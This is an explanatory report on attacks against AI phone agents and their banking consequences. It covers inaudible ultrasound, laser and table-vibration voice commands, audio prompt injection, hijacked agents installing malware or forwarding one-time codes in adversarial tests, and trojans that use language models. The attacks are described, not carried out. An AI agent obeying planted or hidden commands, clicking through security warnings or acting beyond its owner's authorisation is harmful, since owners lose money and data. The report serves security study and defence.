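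Сизов's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that most banks' account agreements hold customers responsible for anyone they give their login to. In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). US law limits these terms because customers can't sign away their federal protection against unauthorised transfers. Keverenge makes the same point about Bank of America's email. California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

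In the EU, the main question is whether the customer consented to the payment itself. If the customer denies authorising it, the bank has to prove that they did, and a record that someone used the customer's login isn't necessarily enough. An owner whose agent paid Ben without being asked therefore has an argument for a refund. The bank could reply that giving an agent control of a banking app was grossly negligent, and it isn't clear how courts would decide. The customer has a weaker case if the account number was mistyped, because a bank that pays the account number it received generally has to help recover the money but doesn't have to replace it.

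China's E-Commerce Law also requires customers to check the amount and the payee before they send a payment order. The law doesn't mention AI agents, but a provider could argue that an owner who let an agent do this unsupervised was at fault.

None of these payment rules makes the agent's maker pay. An owner who wants compensation has to rely on their contract with the maker or on general law.

A confirmation step can also weaken the owner's claim for a refund. If the agent pays the wrong person without asking, the owner can argue that they never authorised the payment. But if they approved it with a fingerprint, even out of habit and after reading a misleading summary, the bank will say they authorised it, and in many cases will probably be right.

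## Can someone else give the agent spoken commands?

Someone nearby can give the agent voice commands, at least under test conditions. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played inaudible commands to a phone running ByteDance's Doubao while people were talking to it, and Doubao carried out about 60% of them. Most other research on voice attacks covers older assistants such as Siri, or AI models that didn't control a phone.

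Older voice assistants matched each command to a function that their developers had built, such as calling a number or turning on airplane mode. An agent accepts almost any request and works out the steps itself, even in apps that have no voice functions. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a single hidden command got Doubao to share the user's live location in a map app and text the link to the attacker's phone.

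Spoken commands are also harder for an agent to identify as untrusted than planted text. A model can learn to distrust instructions in a restaurant review because they reach it as part of a screen. A stranger's command arrives through the microphone, as the owner's requests do, so an agent that ignores every instruction planted on the screen might still obey it.

### Why a microphone picks up ultrasound

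People can't hear sounds above about 20,000 vibrations per second, and phones filter such sounds out of what they record. Attackers can get speech past this filter because microphones slightly distort the sounds they receive. An ideal microphone would produce an electrical signal exactly proportional to the sound, but a real one adds a little of the sound's square:

output = A × s + B × s²

Here s is the sound wave, while A and B depend on the microphone. Suppose someone plays a very high tone, c, whose strength rises and falls with a speech signal, m. The sound is then s = (1 + m) × c, which is too high for people to hear. Its square is:

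s² = (1 + 2m + m²) × c²

The tone c averages zero because it swings equally above and below zero, but c² is never negative and averages one half. The squared term therefore contains ½ + m + ½m², where m is the original speech at its normal pitch. The phone's filter comes after the microphone, so it removes the high tone and leaves the speech. People in the room hear nothing because the audible version exists only as an electrical signal inside the phone.

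### Ultrasound, lasers, tabletops and loudspeakers

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this effect against voice assistants including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. It worked on nearly every device they tried, but the range depended heavily on the microphone. An iPhone 4s recognised commands from 175 cm away, an iPhone 7 Plus only from 18 cm. Background noise also made the attack less reliable. A hidden command to turn on airplane mode worked on an Apple Watch every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a similar attack worked every time on an Android phone three metres away.

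Microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser in step with a spoken command and aimed it at the microphone's opening. They counted the attack as successful at a given distance only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. The attack worked through closed windows, and the researchers used it to control a smart speaker in an office from a bell tower 75 metres away. Phones were harder to reach than speakers.

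In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) sent ultrasound through the table a phone was lying on. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and three of four kinds of table. In one demonstration, they got the phone's assistant to read out a login code from a text message at low volume, and a microphone hidden under the table picked it up. The two phones that resisted were the Huawei Mate 9 and Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the phones' bodies, because the Samsung still resisted when it ran the same operating system as a vulnerable Xiaomi phone.

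All three attacks require equipment near the phone or in sight of it. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, avoided this requirement by using sounds near the upper limit of hearing. Ordinary loudspeakers can play these sounds, so the victim's own loudspeaker can deliver the command to the victim's microphone. *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant* lists YouTube videos, streamed music, voice calls and Zoom meetings as possible carriers.

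| How the command travels | What the researchers tested | Greatest range | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through the air (2017) | 16 kinds of device in *DolphinAttack*, including phones, a smart speaker and a car; an Android phone and a smart speaker in *Inaudible Voice Commands* | 1.75 m in *DolphinAttack*, 3 m in *Inaudible Voice Commands* | Equipment close to the phone |
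| Laser light (2020) | 17 devices, including three phones and a tablet | 5 to 10 m for phones, 20 m for the tablet, at least 110 m for two smart speakers | A clear line of sight to the microphone |
| Vibration through a table (2020) | 17 phones | About 9 m along a metal table | Equipment hidden under the table |
| Near-ultrasound from a loudspeaker (2023) | Voice assistants on phones and smart speakers | No fixed limit, since the sound can arrive over the internet | A loudspeaker near the phone that plays the sound |

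Most of these phones are now old, and manufacturers may have improved their microphones since. The Doubao result suggests the problem still exists, because the inaudible commands in that test relied on the same weakness.

### Instructions hidden in music and calls

Many newer AI models process sound directly instead of converting it to text first. An attacker can alter a recording so that such a model picks up an instruction while people hear only a slight echo. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with speech, music and everyday sounds. Average success rates across 13 models ranged from 79% to 96%, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would ask. Music concealed the changes especially well.

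An attack can work by altering only a short part of a recording. When Chen and colleagues changed 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording, the attack succeeded against the smallest model 58% of the time, and changing 30 seconds raised this to 89%. The attack in that trial aimed only to make the model behave as if it couldn't hear the recording, but the result suggests that someone could hide an instruction in a long video, or in their own audio during an online meeting where an AI is taking notes.

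The same recordings worked on three commercial voice models from Microsoft and Mistral, which had tools for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email. The models used a tool without authorisation in 41% to 65% of trials. But Chen and colleagues sent the recordings to the models as files, so these results don't show that a hidden instruction would still work if a loudspeaker played it and a phone picked it up. None of the models was controlling a phone. The attacker also needed to know the inner workings of the target model or a closely related one, which companies publish for open models but rarely for their strongest ones.

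Warning the model about such attacks barely lowered most success rates, and asking it to check its own answer caught only 28% of attacks. A program that compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request caught 93%. This fell to 69% when the attacker knew about the monitoring and adapted.

### The test on a Doubao phone

Before turning to the phone, Liu and colleagues tested 11 audio models by mixing an attacker's command into recordings of a user speaking. The models followed the attacker 49% of the time on average, ranging from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's lower rate is weak evidence that it is safer, since it completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that process audio better may also pick up more commands meant to go unnoticed.

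Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of users' requests when there was no attack, but only 41% when an attacker's command overlapped with the user's request. An owner would therefore often notice that something had gone wrong, if only because the agent hadn't done what they asked. Attacks that use planted text are harder to notice this way, since the hijacked agents described earlier often finished their owner's task as well.

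In the phone test, 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory asked Doubao to check the weather and plan a route. They didn't know when an attack would come or what form it would take. Each volunteer did ten trials with each of three kinds of command, for 600 trials in total. The volunteers rarely noticed the inaudible commands. Distorted commands that resembled background noise also often worked, but the volunteers tended to notice them. When the commands were in a dialect or a foreign language, the volunteers often heard a voice but didn't understand the command.

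This is good evidence that a hidden voice can steer an agent with system permissions, but the 60% rate applies to one phone, attacked with laboratory equipment. The volunteers had already started talking to Doubao, so the attacker didn't have to wake it. In separate tests from half a metre away, the average success rate was 69% when the sound came from straight ahead and 28% when it came from the side. The location-sharing case is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because the paper's text places it in a noisy office and its illustration in a quiet one.

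### Whose voice is it?

A voice assistant usually waits for a wake word, such as "Hey Siri", and phones can check whether the owner said it. Sugawara and colleagues found that Apple's and Google's assistants checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word, so a different voice could give the command that followed.

The check on the wake word was weak too. Sugawara and colleagues trained three phones and a tablet to recognise a woman's voice, then tried 18 ready-made synthetic voices from a website. Every device accepted at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and woke it with 35 of 89 others. None of these voices imitated the owner's. Software can now clone a person's voice from a short recording, so speaker recognition offers little protection against an attacker who has such a recording.

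Even a perfect check of the speaker's identity might not prevent an attack if someone has tampered with the speech model. In *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»*, Antipov (2026) describes a hidden backdoor triggered by the victim's own voice and says two minutes of recorded speech were enough to plant it. In the headline's example, the owner says hello and the AI hears an order to transfer $5,000. The attacker would first have to get the altered model into the victim's agent, which is much harder than playing a sound.

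Liu and colleagues tried a different check that doesn't need a sample of the owner's voice. Their software separates overlapping voices in a recording and blocks the request if a second speaker seems to be giving a command. This cut the success rate of one kind of ultrasound attack from 82% to 34%, and of another from 71% to 2%. It rarely blocked genuine requests in traffic or on a bus, but it blocked 14% of them in cafeteria noise and 35% in meeting noise. They acknowledge that the check may fail against a good clone of the owner's voice, because both speakers would sound like the same person.

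### Barriers that don't depend on the voice

A locked screen is a better defence against cloned voices. When Sugawara and colleagues ran their tests, the Siri and Alexa apps required the owner to unlock the phone before some commands, such as opening a front door. ByteDance promises that Doubao won't perform sensitive operations on a locked phone without authentication. But a lock doesn't help when the owner is already using the phone, as the volunteers were.

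Better microphones can also block ultrasound, no matter whose voice it carries. In the *DolphinAttack* tests, the iPhone 6 Plus never recognised a hidden command, although one could wake it from 2 cm away. Software can look for traces that ultrasound leaves in a recording. A simple version from Zhang and colleagues correctly sorted all 14 recordings in a very small test. A phone could detect lasers by comparing the signals from its microphones, since a narrow beam hits only one while a voice reaches them all. These defences would not stop an ordinary audible command or an instruction hidden in music.

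The assistant's spoken reply may alert the owner, but attackers can first tell the assistant to lower the volume. Yan and colleagues found that replies at the lowest setting were hard to make out from about 25 cm away, even in a quiet room. Five volunteers who weren't looking at their phones noticed nothing.

An agent is harder to hide than these older assistants because it opens apps and types on the screen. In the Tsinghua comparison, Doubao took more than seven minutes on average to complete a simple task, so an owner who can see the phone has plenty of time to intervene. This protection disappears if the phone is face down, and it will be weaker for agents that work on a virtual display in the background, as Google plans.

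Confirmation steps help only if the attacker can't answer them. A cloned voice can say "yes" but can't supply a fingerprint. Even the owner's own "yes" can be misleading. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026) reports that the security company SafeBreach showed this with Google's Gemini, which skipped the text of links when it read notifications aloud. An attacker could put a question in a link, so an owner who said "yes" to what they heard would also approve something they hadn't heard. Google improved its filter in November 2025 to reduce the problem. Asking for confirmation helped in a few of the trials by Chen and colleagues. Mistral's small model often asked before sending an email, and the attack that read a calendar and emailed its contents succeeded against it 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% for the two models tested alongside it.

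### How likely this is compared with planted text

For most owners, planted text is a more likely danger than an ultrasound or laser attack. Someone can post a single product review from anywhere and wait for thousands of agents to read it. To use ultrasound or a laser, an attacker has to find a particular phone, get equipment close to it or in sight of it, and choose a moment when the agent will listen. That effort makes sense against a chosen victim, such as an executive who always sits at the same desk, but little sense for stealing small amounts from strangers.

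Sounds that arrive over the internet could change this, because one video can reach as many people as one review. But the agent still has to be listening when the video plays, and on many phones the sound also has to pass as the owner's voice. A hostile app could also play a sound without the attacker being nearby. Sugawara and colleagues cite earlier research in which apps with no special permissions played spoken commands to nearby assistants. The owner could hear those commands, so they would work best when nobody was around.

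An attacker could more realistically reach many phones through audio that the agent opens as a file. An owner might ask an agent to summarise a voice message or find a recipe in a video, and the recording then goes to the AI model without passing through a loudspeaker or microphone. The attacker doesn't need the wake word or the owner's voice. Commands in the recording work like planted text, but a filter that checks only written words would miss them.

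## Is a hijacked agent the same thing as a banking trojan?

A hijacked agent isn't the same thing as a banking trojan, although they have much the same power over a phone and either could send the owner's money to a thief. A trojan serves criminals from the start and stays on the phone until someone removes it. An attacker has to hijack an agent that otherwise works for its owner, and may control it for only one task. This difference largely disappears if the attacker uses the agent to install malware.

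### How a trojan gets from a fake app to a transfer

Banking trojans get most of their power from the accessibility service. *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue last revised in May 2026, lists eight examples of malware that misuses it, including GodFather, which copied one-time codes from Google's authenticator app, and Chameleon, which switched phones from fingerprint or face checks to a PIN, which is easier to steal.

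Only the phone's owner can turn on an accessibility service, so criminals have to trick the owner into doing it. CERT Polska's *Analysis of FvncBot campaign* (2026) follows one such trick from the victim's side. CERT Polska, which handles computer security incidents in Poland, examined a version of the FvncBot trojan that posed as a security app from the Polish bank SGB. The infection went like this:

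1. The victim opens the fake bank app, which claims to need an extra component.
2. The victim allows the installation. The component is a second app with a name that makes it look like part of Android.
3. The fake bank app sends the victim to the phone's settings to turn on an accessibility service called "System Update".
4. The fake app announces that everything is working, while the second app registers the phone with the criminals' server.

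The criminals can then tap and swipe, record what the victim types, watch the screen live and draw overlays. FvncBot also turns the accessibility tree into a file that lists the text, position and role of each item on the screen. Many phone agents send their AI models much the same information.

*New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025), by the mobile security company ThreatFabric, describes how criminals get from accessibility control of a phone to a payment. ThreatFabric found the Herodotus trojan in Italy and Brazil, where it posed as a bank app and a payment company's security module. Its developer was already offering to rent it to other criminals.

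Once Herodotus has accessibility rights, it shows a fake loading screen to hide that it is granting itself more permissions. It sends a list of the phone's apps to a server, which picks the ones to attack and supplies a fake login page for each. When the victim opens one of these apps, Herodotus covers it with the fake page and captures the login. It can also read one-time codes in text messages.

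The criminals then control the phone remotely, open the real bank app and fill in a transfer. Meanwhile, the victim sees a message that the bank is checking their details. The message hides the transfer and may delay the victim's call to the bank.

Criminals use the victim's own phone because a login from a new device could look suspicious. Certo's *Advanced Android Trojan Evades Fraud Checks by Acting Human* says that financial systems often treat a customer's phone as trusted. Security companies call this "on-device fraud", and Malwarebytes' *ToxicPanda 2.0 can take over your Android phone and banking apps* (2026) describes it as the main purpose of another trojan, ToxicPanda 2.0. Some trojans don't need a criminal to operate the phone. RatOn, which targeted people in the Czech Republic, can make transfers automatically, according to Tom's Guide's *This new Android banking trojan can automatically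 transfer money off your phone*.

A trojan can also use its accessibility rights to gain more access to the phone. ThaiCERT's *ToxicPanda 2.0 Malware Uses VPN Permissions to Block Google Play* reports that ToxicPanda can switch on wireless debugging, connect to the phone over ADB, and then grant itself more permissions. A victim who agreed only to an accessibility service may therefore have also given the trojan a debugging connection.

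### Trojan and agent compared

The table compares a typical banking trojan with an agent that an attacker has hijacked through planted text. An agent's exact powers depend on whether it uses the accessibility service, ADB or system permissions.

| | Banking trojan | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reading | Can watch the screen and record typing at any time | Reads the screens it visits during a task |
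| Input injection | Taps, swipes and types through the accessibility service, sometimes also over ADB | Does the same through whichever route the agent uses |
| Overlays | Draws fake login pages and "please wait" screens | Rarely needs any, because it can use the real apps |
| Concealment | Poses as a bank or system app and hides what it does | The owner knows the agent is there but may not notice a wrong action |
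| Persistence | Stays until removed; some trojans resist removal | Often ends with the task, unless the attacker leaves a false memory or malware |
| Attacker's channel of command | A connection to the criminals' server | Text, images or sound that the agent takes in |
| Reliability | A criminal watching the screen can correct mistakes | Varies from complete failure to success in nearly every trial |
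| Owner's consent | The owner agrees because of a deception | The owner agrees to the agent but not to the attacker's instructions |
| Detection | A scanner may recognise the malware | A scanner finds only the normal agent; a log may reveal the wrong action |
| Removal | The owner uninstalls it, if the trojan allows this | The owner stops the agent and clears its memory; the maker has to fix the weakness |

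How the attacker sends commands makes a big practical difference. A trojan's operator can see an unexpected warning and respond to it, whereas someone who plants text in a review usually has to guess what the agent will encounter and may never find out why an attack failed. Criminals also work to protect their command channel. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a new variant of the TrickMo trojan receives commands through TON, a decentralised network, which presumably makes the channel harder to shut down.

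Trojans can also be difficult to remove. The security company ESET found that one called PromptSpy places invisible windows over the buttons for uninstalling it or turning off its accessibility service. To remove it, the owner first has to restart the phone in Safe Mode, which disables user-installed apps. A legitimate maker has no reason to build an agent that blocks its own removal, and even a hijacked agent normally stops when its owner switches it off.

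### One fraudulent transfer, made both ways

Suppose a phone's owner owes a plumber €400, and a thief wants the money. In the first version, the owner has installed a banking trojan disguised as a security app and turned on its accessibility service. A day later, the owner opens the bank app to pay the plumber and types the login into a fake page. While a "please wait" message covers the screen, the thief logs in to the real app, enters an accomplice's account number, reads the one-time code from a text message and sends the €400. If the bank warns that the payee's name doesn't match the account number, only the thief sees the warning.

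Herodotus can make such a transfer look more human by entering text one character at a time, with random pauses of 0.3 to 3 seconds between characters. If the pauses are spread evenly over that range, entering a 27-character Italian account number takes about 43 seconds. ThreatFabric thinks this could fool simple systems that look for typing at machine speed, but not newer ones that learn how each customer behaves.

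In the second version, the phone has no malware, and the owner asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The thief has sent an email claiming that the plumber has changed banks. The agent reads the email, opens the bank app, and enters €400 and the thief's account number. The owner unlocks the app with a fingerprint and approves the payment, because the name and amount look right.

Such an email can fool people who have no agent, so the agent isn't solely to blame. But an owner paying by hand might have wondered why the plumber had changed banks. Because the agent dealt with the email itself, the owner had no chance to notice the change.

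In both versions, the bank receives almost the same request, made from the customer's usual phone after a valid login, to send €400 to a new payee. But the criminal with the trojan still has the login and control of the phone, and can return the next day to take the rest of the money. The thief who sent the email has to send another message and wait for the owner to make another suitable request to the agent.

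### From a hostile advertisement to installed malware

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between agents and malware in *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts*. They tested whether outsiders could get eight research agents to do the kinds of things malware does, then matched the results to categories in MITRE's catalogue. They ran the agents from computers, using emulated phones and some real ones. The attackers could only place text in advertisements, embedded web pages, emails and messages, and didn't control the phone or the agent.

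Du and colleagues ran each of eight attacks ten times on each agent and recorded whether the agent received the planted text, planned to follow it and completed the whole attack. They also gave each agent a comparable harmless task, to distinguish agents that resisted an attack from those that were unable to carry it out. They report 1,880 test cases in one place and more than 2,000 trials in another.

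One agent, Mobile-Agent-E running on GPT-4o, was far more vulnerable than the rest, so the table lists it separately.

| What the attacker wanted | Main MITRE categories | Mobile-Agent-E | Other seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tap on a fraudulent advertisement | Impact | 9 of 10 | 66 of 70 |
| A private note typed into a fake page | Initial access | 7 of 10 | 40 of 70 |
| A login typed into a fake page | Initial access | 10 of 10 | 31 of 70 |
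| Malware installed from a website | Execution, defence evasion, command and control | 9 of 10 | 6 of 70 |
| An app installed from Google Play and given permissions | Persistence, privilege escalation | 8 of 10 | 16 of 70 |
| A one-time code forwarded | Credential access | 9 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
| A contact's phone number sent by email | Lateral movement, exfiltration | 7 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
| Network details sent by email | Discovery, collection | 9 of 10 | 0 of 70 |

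In the malware test, a notes app displayed an ad that presented a download as a necessary step before writing a note. In the example Du and colleagues describe, the agent opened a download page, accepted the browser's warning that the file might be harmful, and pressed the install button. Android's warnings are meant to make a person stop and think, but the agent treated them as steps in its task.

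AppAgent, which was designed to work in a single app, accounted for all six of the other successful malware installations. According to the abstract, advanced agents able to work across several apps "consistently" completed such installations, but only one of the five agents in that group did.

The failures aren't strong evidence of safety either. Only Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent could reliably download a harmless app, succeeding ten times out of ten. The other six agents each succeeded at most once. The agent M3A planned to install the malware in all ten trials but got stuck on the cluttered download page. A more capable agent with the same judgement might have installed it.

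T3A offers better evidence that agents can resist. It answered ordinary emails in all ten trials. In the three attacks that required it to move between apps, it received the planted text in all 30 trials and never began to follow it. Du and colleagues credit its design, which uses a text description of the screen instead of screenshots. That may not fully explain the result, since Deivasigamani and colleagues found that agents using only such descriptions often followed planted instructions.

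Du and colleagues found that the success of the simplest attack depended heavily on the channel the attacker used. Full-screen advertisements that interrupted a task succeeded in 93.75% of trials. Emails succeeded in 12.5% and WhatsApp messages in 11.25%, mostly because of Mobile-Agent-E. Anyone with the owner's address can send an email, but to use the advertisements an attacker has to get malicious advertising software into an app, which already gives them a way to reach many phones.

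These results are from October 2025, and the models were already old then. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. When Du and colleagues tried four models in the M3A agent, the fraudulent advertisement worked in eight of ten trials with GPT-4.1 and in none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Gemini also ignored helpful text on the screen, so it may not have been using on-screen text. Newer models may be better at recognising attacks, but they may also be better at carrying out the long attacks that most of these agents failed to complete.

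The match with MITRE's categories shows that a hijacked agent can have many of the same effects as malware. It doesn't show that the agent works like malware or lasts as long. For example, Du and colleagues assign the malware test to "command and control" because installed malware could connect to a criminal's server, but they counted a trial as a success once the agent had downloaded and installed the malware.

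### Why a bank may treat them alike

A hijacked agent can be harder for a bank to identify than a trojan. A bank's app may include software that recognises known malware, a defence ThreatFabric recommends against Herodotus. But a hijacked agent is the same program as one working properly, so there is no malware to recognise.

Some methods for finding trojans would also flag agents that are working normally. MITRE ATT&CK suggests looking for accessibility services that receive information from many apps, including sensitive ones, because assistive software with a single purpose wouldn't do this. A general-purpose agent that uses the accessibility service would do this whether or not someone had hijacked it.

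Fraud-detection systems that learn each customer's habits would probably detect when an agent first started using the bank's app. If the bank then accepted the agent's behaviour as normal for that customer, the system might become less likely to detect a trojan that behaved the same way.

An attacker who hijacks an agent also skips the hardest part of a trojan campaign, which is persuading the owner to hand over control. CERT Polska advises people to treat it as a critical warning sign if an app asks to install other apps and then requests accessibility access. That advice can protect people from FvncBot, but not someone who has deliberately given a trustworthy agent control of the phone and then receives a malicious email.

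Agents could make the advice harder to follow. Because of Google Play's rule against autonomous agents, an owner who wants one that uses the accessibility service has to install it from elsewhere and then turn on the service. These are almost the steps that CERT Polska warns about. A criminal could pass off a trojan as an AI agent, and its request to read and control the whole phone would seem reasonable. Agents that the phone's maker builds in avoid this problem because the owner doesn't have to install them or give them accessibility access.

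### Why the difference still matters

The comparison with a trojan is less convincing as an argument against agents in general. A trojan has no legitimate purpose, so its victim loses nothing when it is blocked, but blocking every agent also stops the ones that work properly.

An agent also has a maker who can repair it. When someone discovers an attack on a commercial agent, the company can change the model, add a filter or switch off a feature. Shi saw ByteDance's defences change in this way during the DARKNAVY research. Open-source projects can publish fixes, but owners have to install them. A trojan's developers release updates to steal from more people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Updated ToxicPanda Variant Targets 140+ Banking and Crypto Apps* reports that the first version of ToxicPanda targeted 16 banking apps, while the new one can imitate the login pages of 349 financial institutions.

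A maker can repair a hijacked agent only if it finds out about the problem, and the repair doesn't help someone who has already lost money. The owner may not realise that the agent caused the wrong payment, particularly if it also completed the task correctly. A trojan that empties an account is usually more obvious.

The two also call for different responses from the victim. Someone with a trojan should stop using that phone for banking, remove the malware and change their passwords from another device. After a hijack, it may be enough to stop the agent, tell the bank and clear the agent's memory. But the owner often won't know which has happened, so it is safer to assume there is malware until a check of the phone suggests otherwise.

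### When a hijack outlasts its task

A hijack is more like a trojan if it changes what the agent does later. The false memories that Zou and colleagues warn about could do this. If a planted message gets the agent to save a thief's account number as the plumber's, every later payment to the plumber may go to the thief. The attacker doesn't have to reach the agent again, and deleting the original message doesn't correct the saved number.

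A false memory is still much more limited than a trojan. It doesn't let the attacker see the screen or send new commands directly, and it affects only tasks in which the agent uses it. The owner or maker can delete it, as long as the agent lets them see what it has stored.

Scheduled tasks can also give an attacker repeated access. If an agent summarises the same web page every morning, someone who can edit the page gets a new chance to steer the agent each day, and can change the text if the previous attempt failed.

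A hijacked agent comes closest to a banking trojan when it installs a malicious app, because the app stays on the phone after the agent has finished. In the Google Play test by Du and colleagues, AppAgent installed a calendar app and gave it access to the calendar and notifications. An app like this could keep collecting information in the background, but it wouldn't have accessibility-level control, which the owner has to turn on separately.

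An agent may take that step as well. Qian and colleagues found that when a hostile app opened the accessibility settings, agents often finished switching on the app's service. Newer versions of Android make this harder for apps from outside official stores, but Herodotus gets around the restriction by using one app to install another. If an attacker got an agent to install a trojan and turn on the trojan's accessibility service, the phone would have an ordinary banking trojan, and fixing or removing the agent would no longer be enough to secure it. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Du and colleagues measured how often an attacker could complete this sequence.

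### Trojans that use a language model

Some malware now uses the same kind of AI model as phone agents. ESET reported the first known Android example, PromptSpy, in February 2026. Trojans usually follow fixed scripts, which can fail when a button is in a different place on another company's phone. PromptSpy instead sends Google's Gemini a description of the screen, including the text and position of each item. Gemini replies with an action, PromptSpy carries it out through the accessibility service, and this repeats until Gemini confirms the goal has been reached.

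Phone agents use the same loop, but PromptSpy relied on Gemini only to stay pinned in the list of recent apps, so that neither the owner nor Android could easily close it. The rest of PromptSpy gave criminals ordinary remote control of the phone. ESET hadn't seen it on any of its customers' phones and thought it might be only a proof of concept, but a website that appeared to distribute it suggested that criminals might have been targeting people in Argentina.

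PromptSpy also shows that AI companies, like banks, can have trouble telling malware from a legitimate agent. Its instructions to Gemini described an Android automation assistant and asked for help pinning an app, which a legitimate agent might also do. Google would have had difficulty recognising the request as malicious from its content alone. However, a trojan that depends on a commercial AI service stops getting answers if the company blocks its access.

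A trojan called RatHat went further by using a live AI assistant to choose its actions. Poireault (2026), in *New ‘RatHat’ Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data*, reported its discovery by the security company Zimperium in September. According to Arntz (2026), in *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*, RatHat gives the assistant access to the accessibility tree so it can decide where to tap or scroll. Because RatHat's actions vary from phone to phone, security software that looks for known patterns is less likely to catch it.

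RatHat still steals most of its information by conventional means. It uses fake login pages to capture passwords and one-time codes, and it works out the phone's PIN from where the owner touches the screen. It can also reinstall itself after the owner removes it. Arntz describes the AI's control of the phone as semi-autonomous and doesn't say that the AI has made a bank transfer by itself.

Some trojans described as using AI don't let a model operate the phone. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that ArcticRAT uses xAI's Grok to find security codes in stolen messages. Zimperium's *Threat Intelligence* adds that it also looks for account balances, which could help criminals choose whom to rob first. Group-IB's *RemControl* (2026) reports that the criminals behind RemControl used AI to help build their infrastructure. These uses can make crime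 cheaper or faster, but they have little to do with the risks of giving an agent control of a phone.

RatHat and PromptSpy aren't hijacked agents either, because they never worked for the phone's owner. They do suggest that as trojans adopt AI models, banks will find it harder to tell trojans from agents by how they move through an app.

### Has anyone lost money through a hijacked phone agent?

The reports on these trojans describe no confirmed theft through a hijacked phone agent. Du and colleagues ran all their attacks on test devices, and Mills's article about AI agents in American bank accounts doesn't mention a customer who lost money.

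Trojans, by contrast, are already a large criminal business. *New Zimperium Report Finds Banking Malware Expands Global Reach* (FF News, 2026) reports that Zimperium tracked 34 active malware families in 2025, targeting 1,243 financial institutions in 90 countries, and that financial transactions driven by Android malware rose 67% in a year. Zimperium sells protection against such malware, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but several other security companies have documented active campaigns.

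The lack of confirmed thefts through agents is only weak evidence that they are safe. Far fewer people use phone agents than banking apps, so criminals have had less reason to attack them. Doubao, one of the best-known agents, doesn't operate banking apps. If a hijacked agent did send money to a thief, the bank might record the payment as the customer's own or blame a trojan.

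## What happens when one company controls many phones?

An agent's maker can often reach every phone the agent runs on, so one mistake or break-in at the company can affect all of them at once. The attacks described so far hijack one agent at a time, through an app on its phone or something it reads or hears. An intruder in the maker's systems wouldn't need to trick the agent, because the agent already takes its instructions from those systems.

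### What the phones share

The table describes a built-in agent whose AI model runs on a company's servers, as Doubao's does for tasks that need planning.

| Shared part | What an intruder could gain there |
|---|---|
| AI model | A copy on which to practise attacks; if the intruder can alter the original, bad decisions on every phone that uses it |
| Standing instructions, which tell the model how to behave in every task | A way to weaken confirmations or add an order to every task |
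| Stored guidance, such as notes on how to use an app | Influence over every task in that app |
| Servers that receive screens and return actions | A view of the screens, including any passwords and codes on them, and control of the next tap |
| Update channel | The power to replace the agent program and its safety checks, if the phones accept the update as genuine |
| Staff accounts | Whatever the account allows, from reading logs to changing any of the parts above |

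An attack that exploits a weakness in the shared model spreads more slowly than one launched from the company's servers. Text that fools one agent may fool them all, but each agent has to come across it first. The servers are in contact with every phone that is working on a task, so an intruder there could send a harmful action to all of those phones within minutes. If the servers can also start tasks, the intruder doesn't have to wait for owners to request one.

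Many owners wouldn't be watching the agent work. According to DoNews' *全球首款AI智能体手机正式上市！努比亚NaviX Ultra 5499元起*, the agent on the consumer Doubao phone keeps working while the phone is locked, and a single task can take hundreds of steps over tens of minutes.

Someone who controls a phone over ADB with a model on their own computer doesn't depend on a company's servers, but still runs the same framework code as everyone else who downloads it. A tampered release would reach all of them, and so would poisoned guidance like the kind that hijacked MobileRun in every trial. An agent that uses the accessibility service gets updates from its developer, and a new version normally keeps the access the owner granted to the old one.

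### The same average, but all at once

Suppose a million phones run agents, and each phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, 100 phones will have such a failure each year. If the failures are independent, the actual number will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

Now suppose the only risk is a failure at the maker that hits every phone, and that it also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. The average is still 100 phones a year. But in 9,999 years out of 10,000 no phones fail, and in the remaining year all million fail together.

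An individual owner faces the same risk whether phones are compromised separately or all at once through the company that controls them, but a bank faces a greater risk when it happens all at once, because its fraud team can investigate 100 disputed payments in a year but not a million in a day. Attackers also gain far more by breaking into the company, and may spend months on an attack that gives them control of a million phones.

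A good safety record is also much less informative when one failure would affect all the phones at once. When phones fail separately, the maker can count the failures and learn the true rate within a year or two. If the risk of a shared failure is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten years without one are almost certain, but they are also about 90% likely if the risk is 1 in 100 a year.

Real risks fall between these extremes, since phones run different versions of the software and owners use their agents at different times.

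### How many phones an agent can operate

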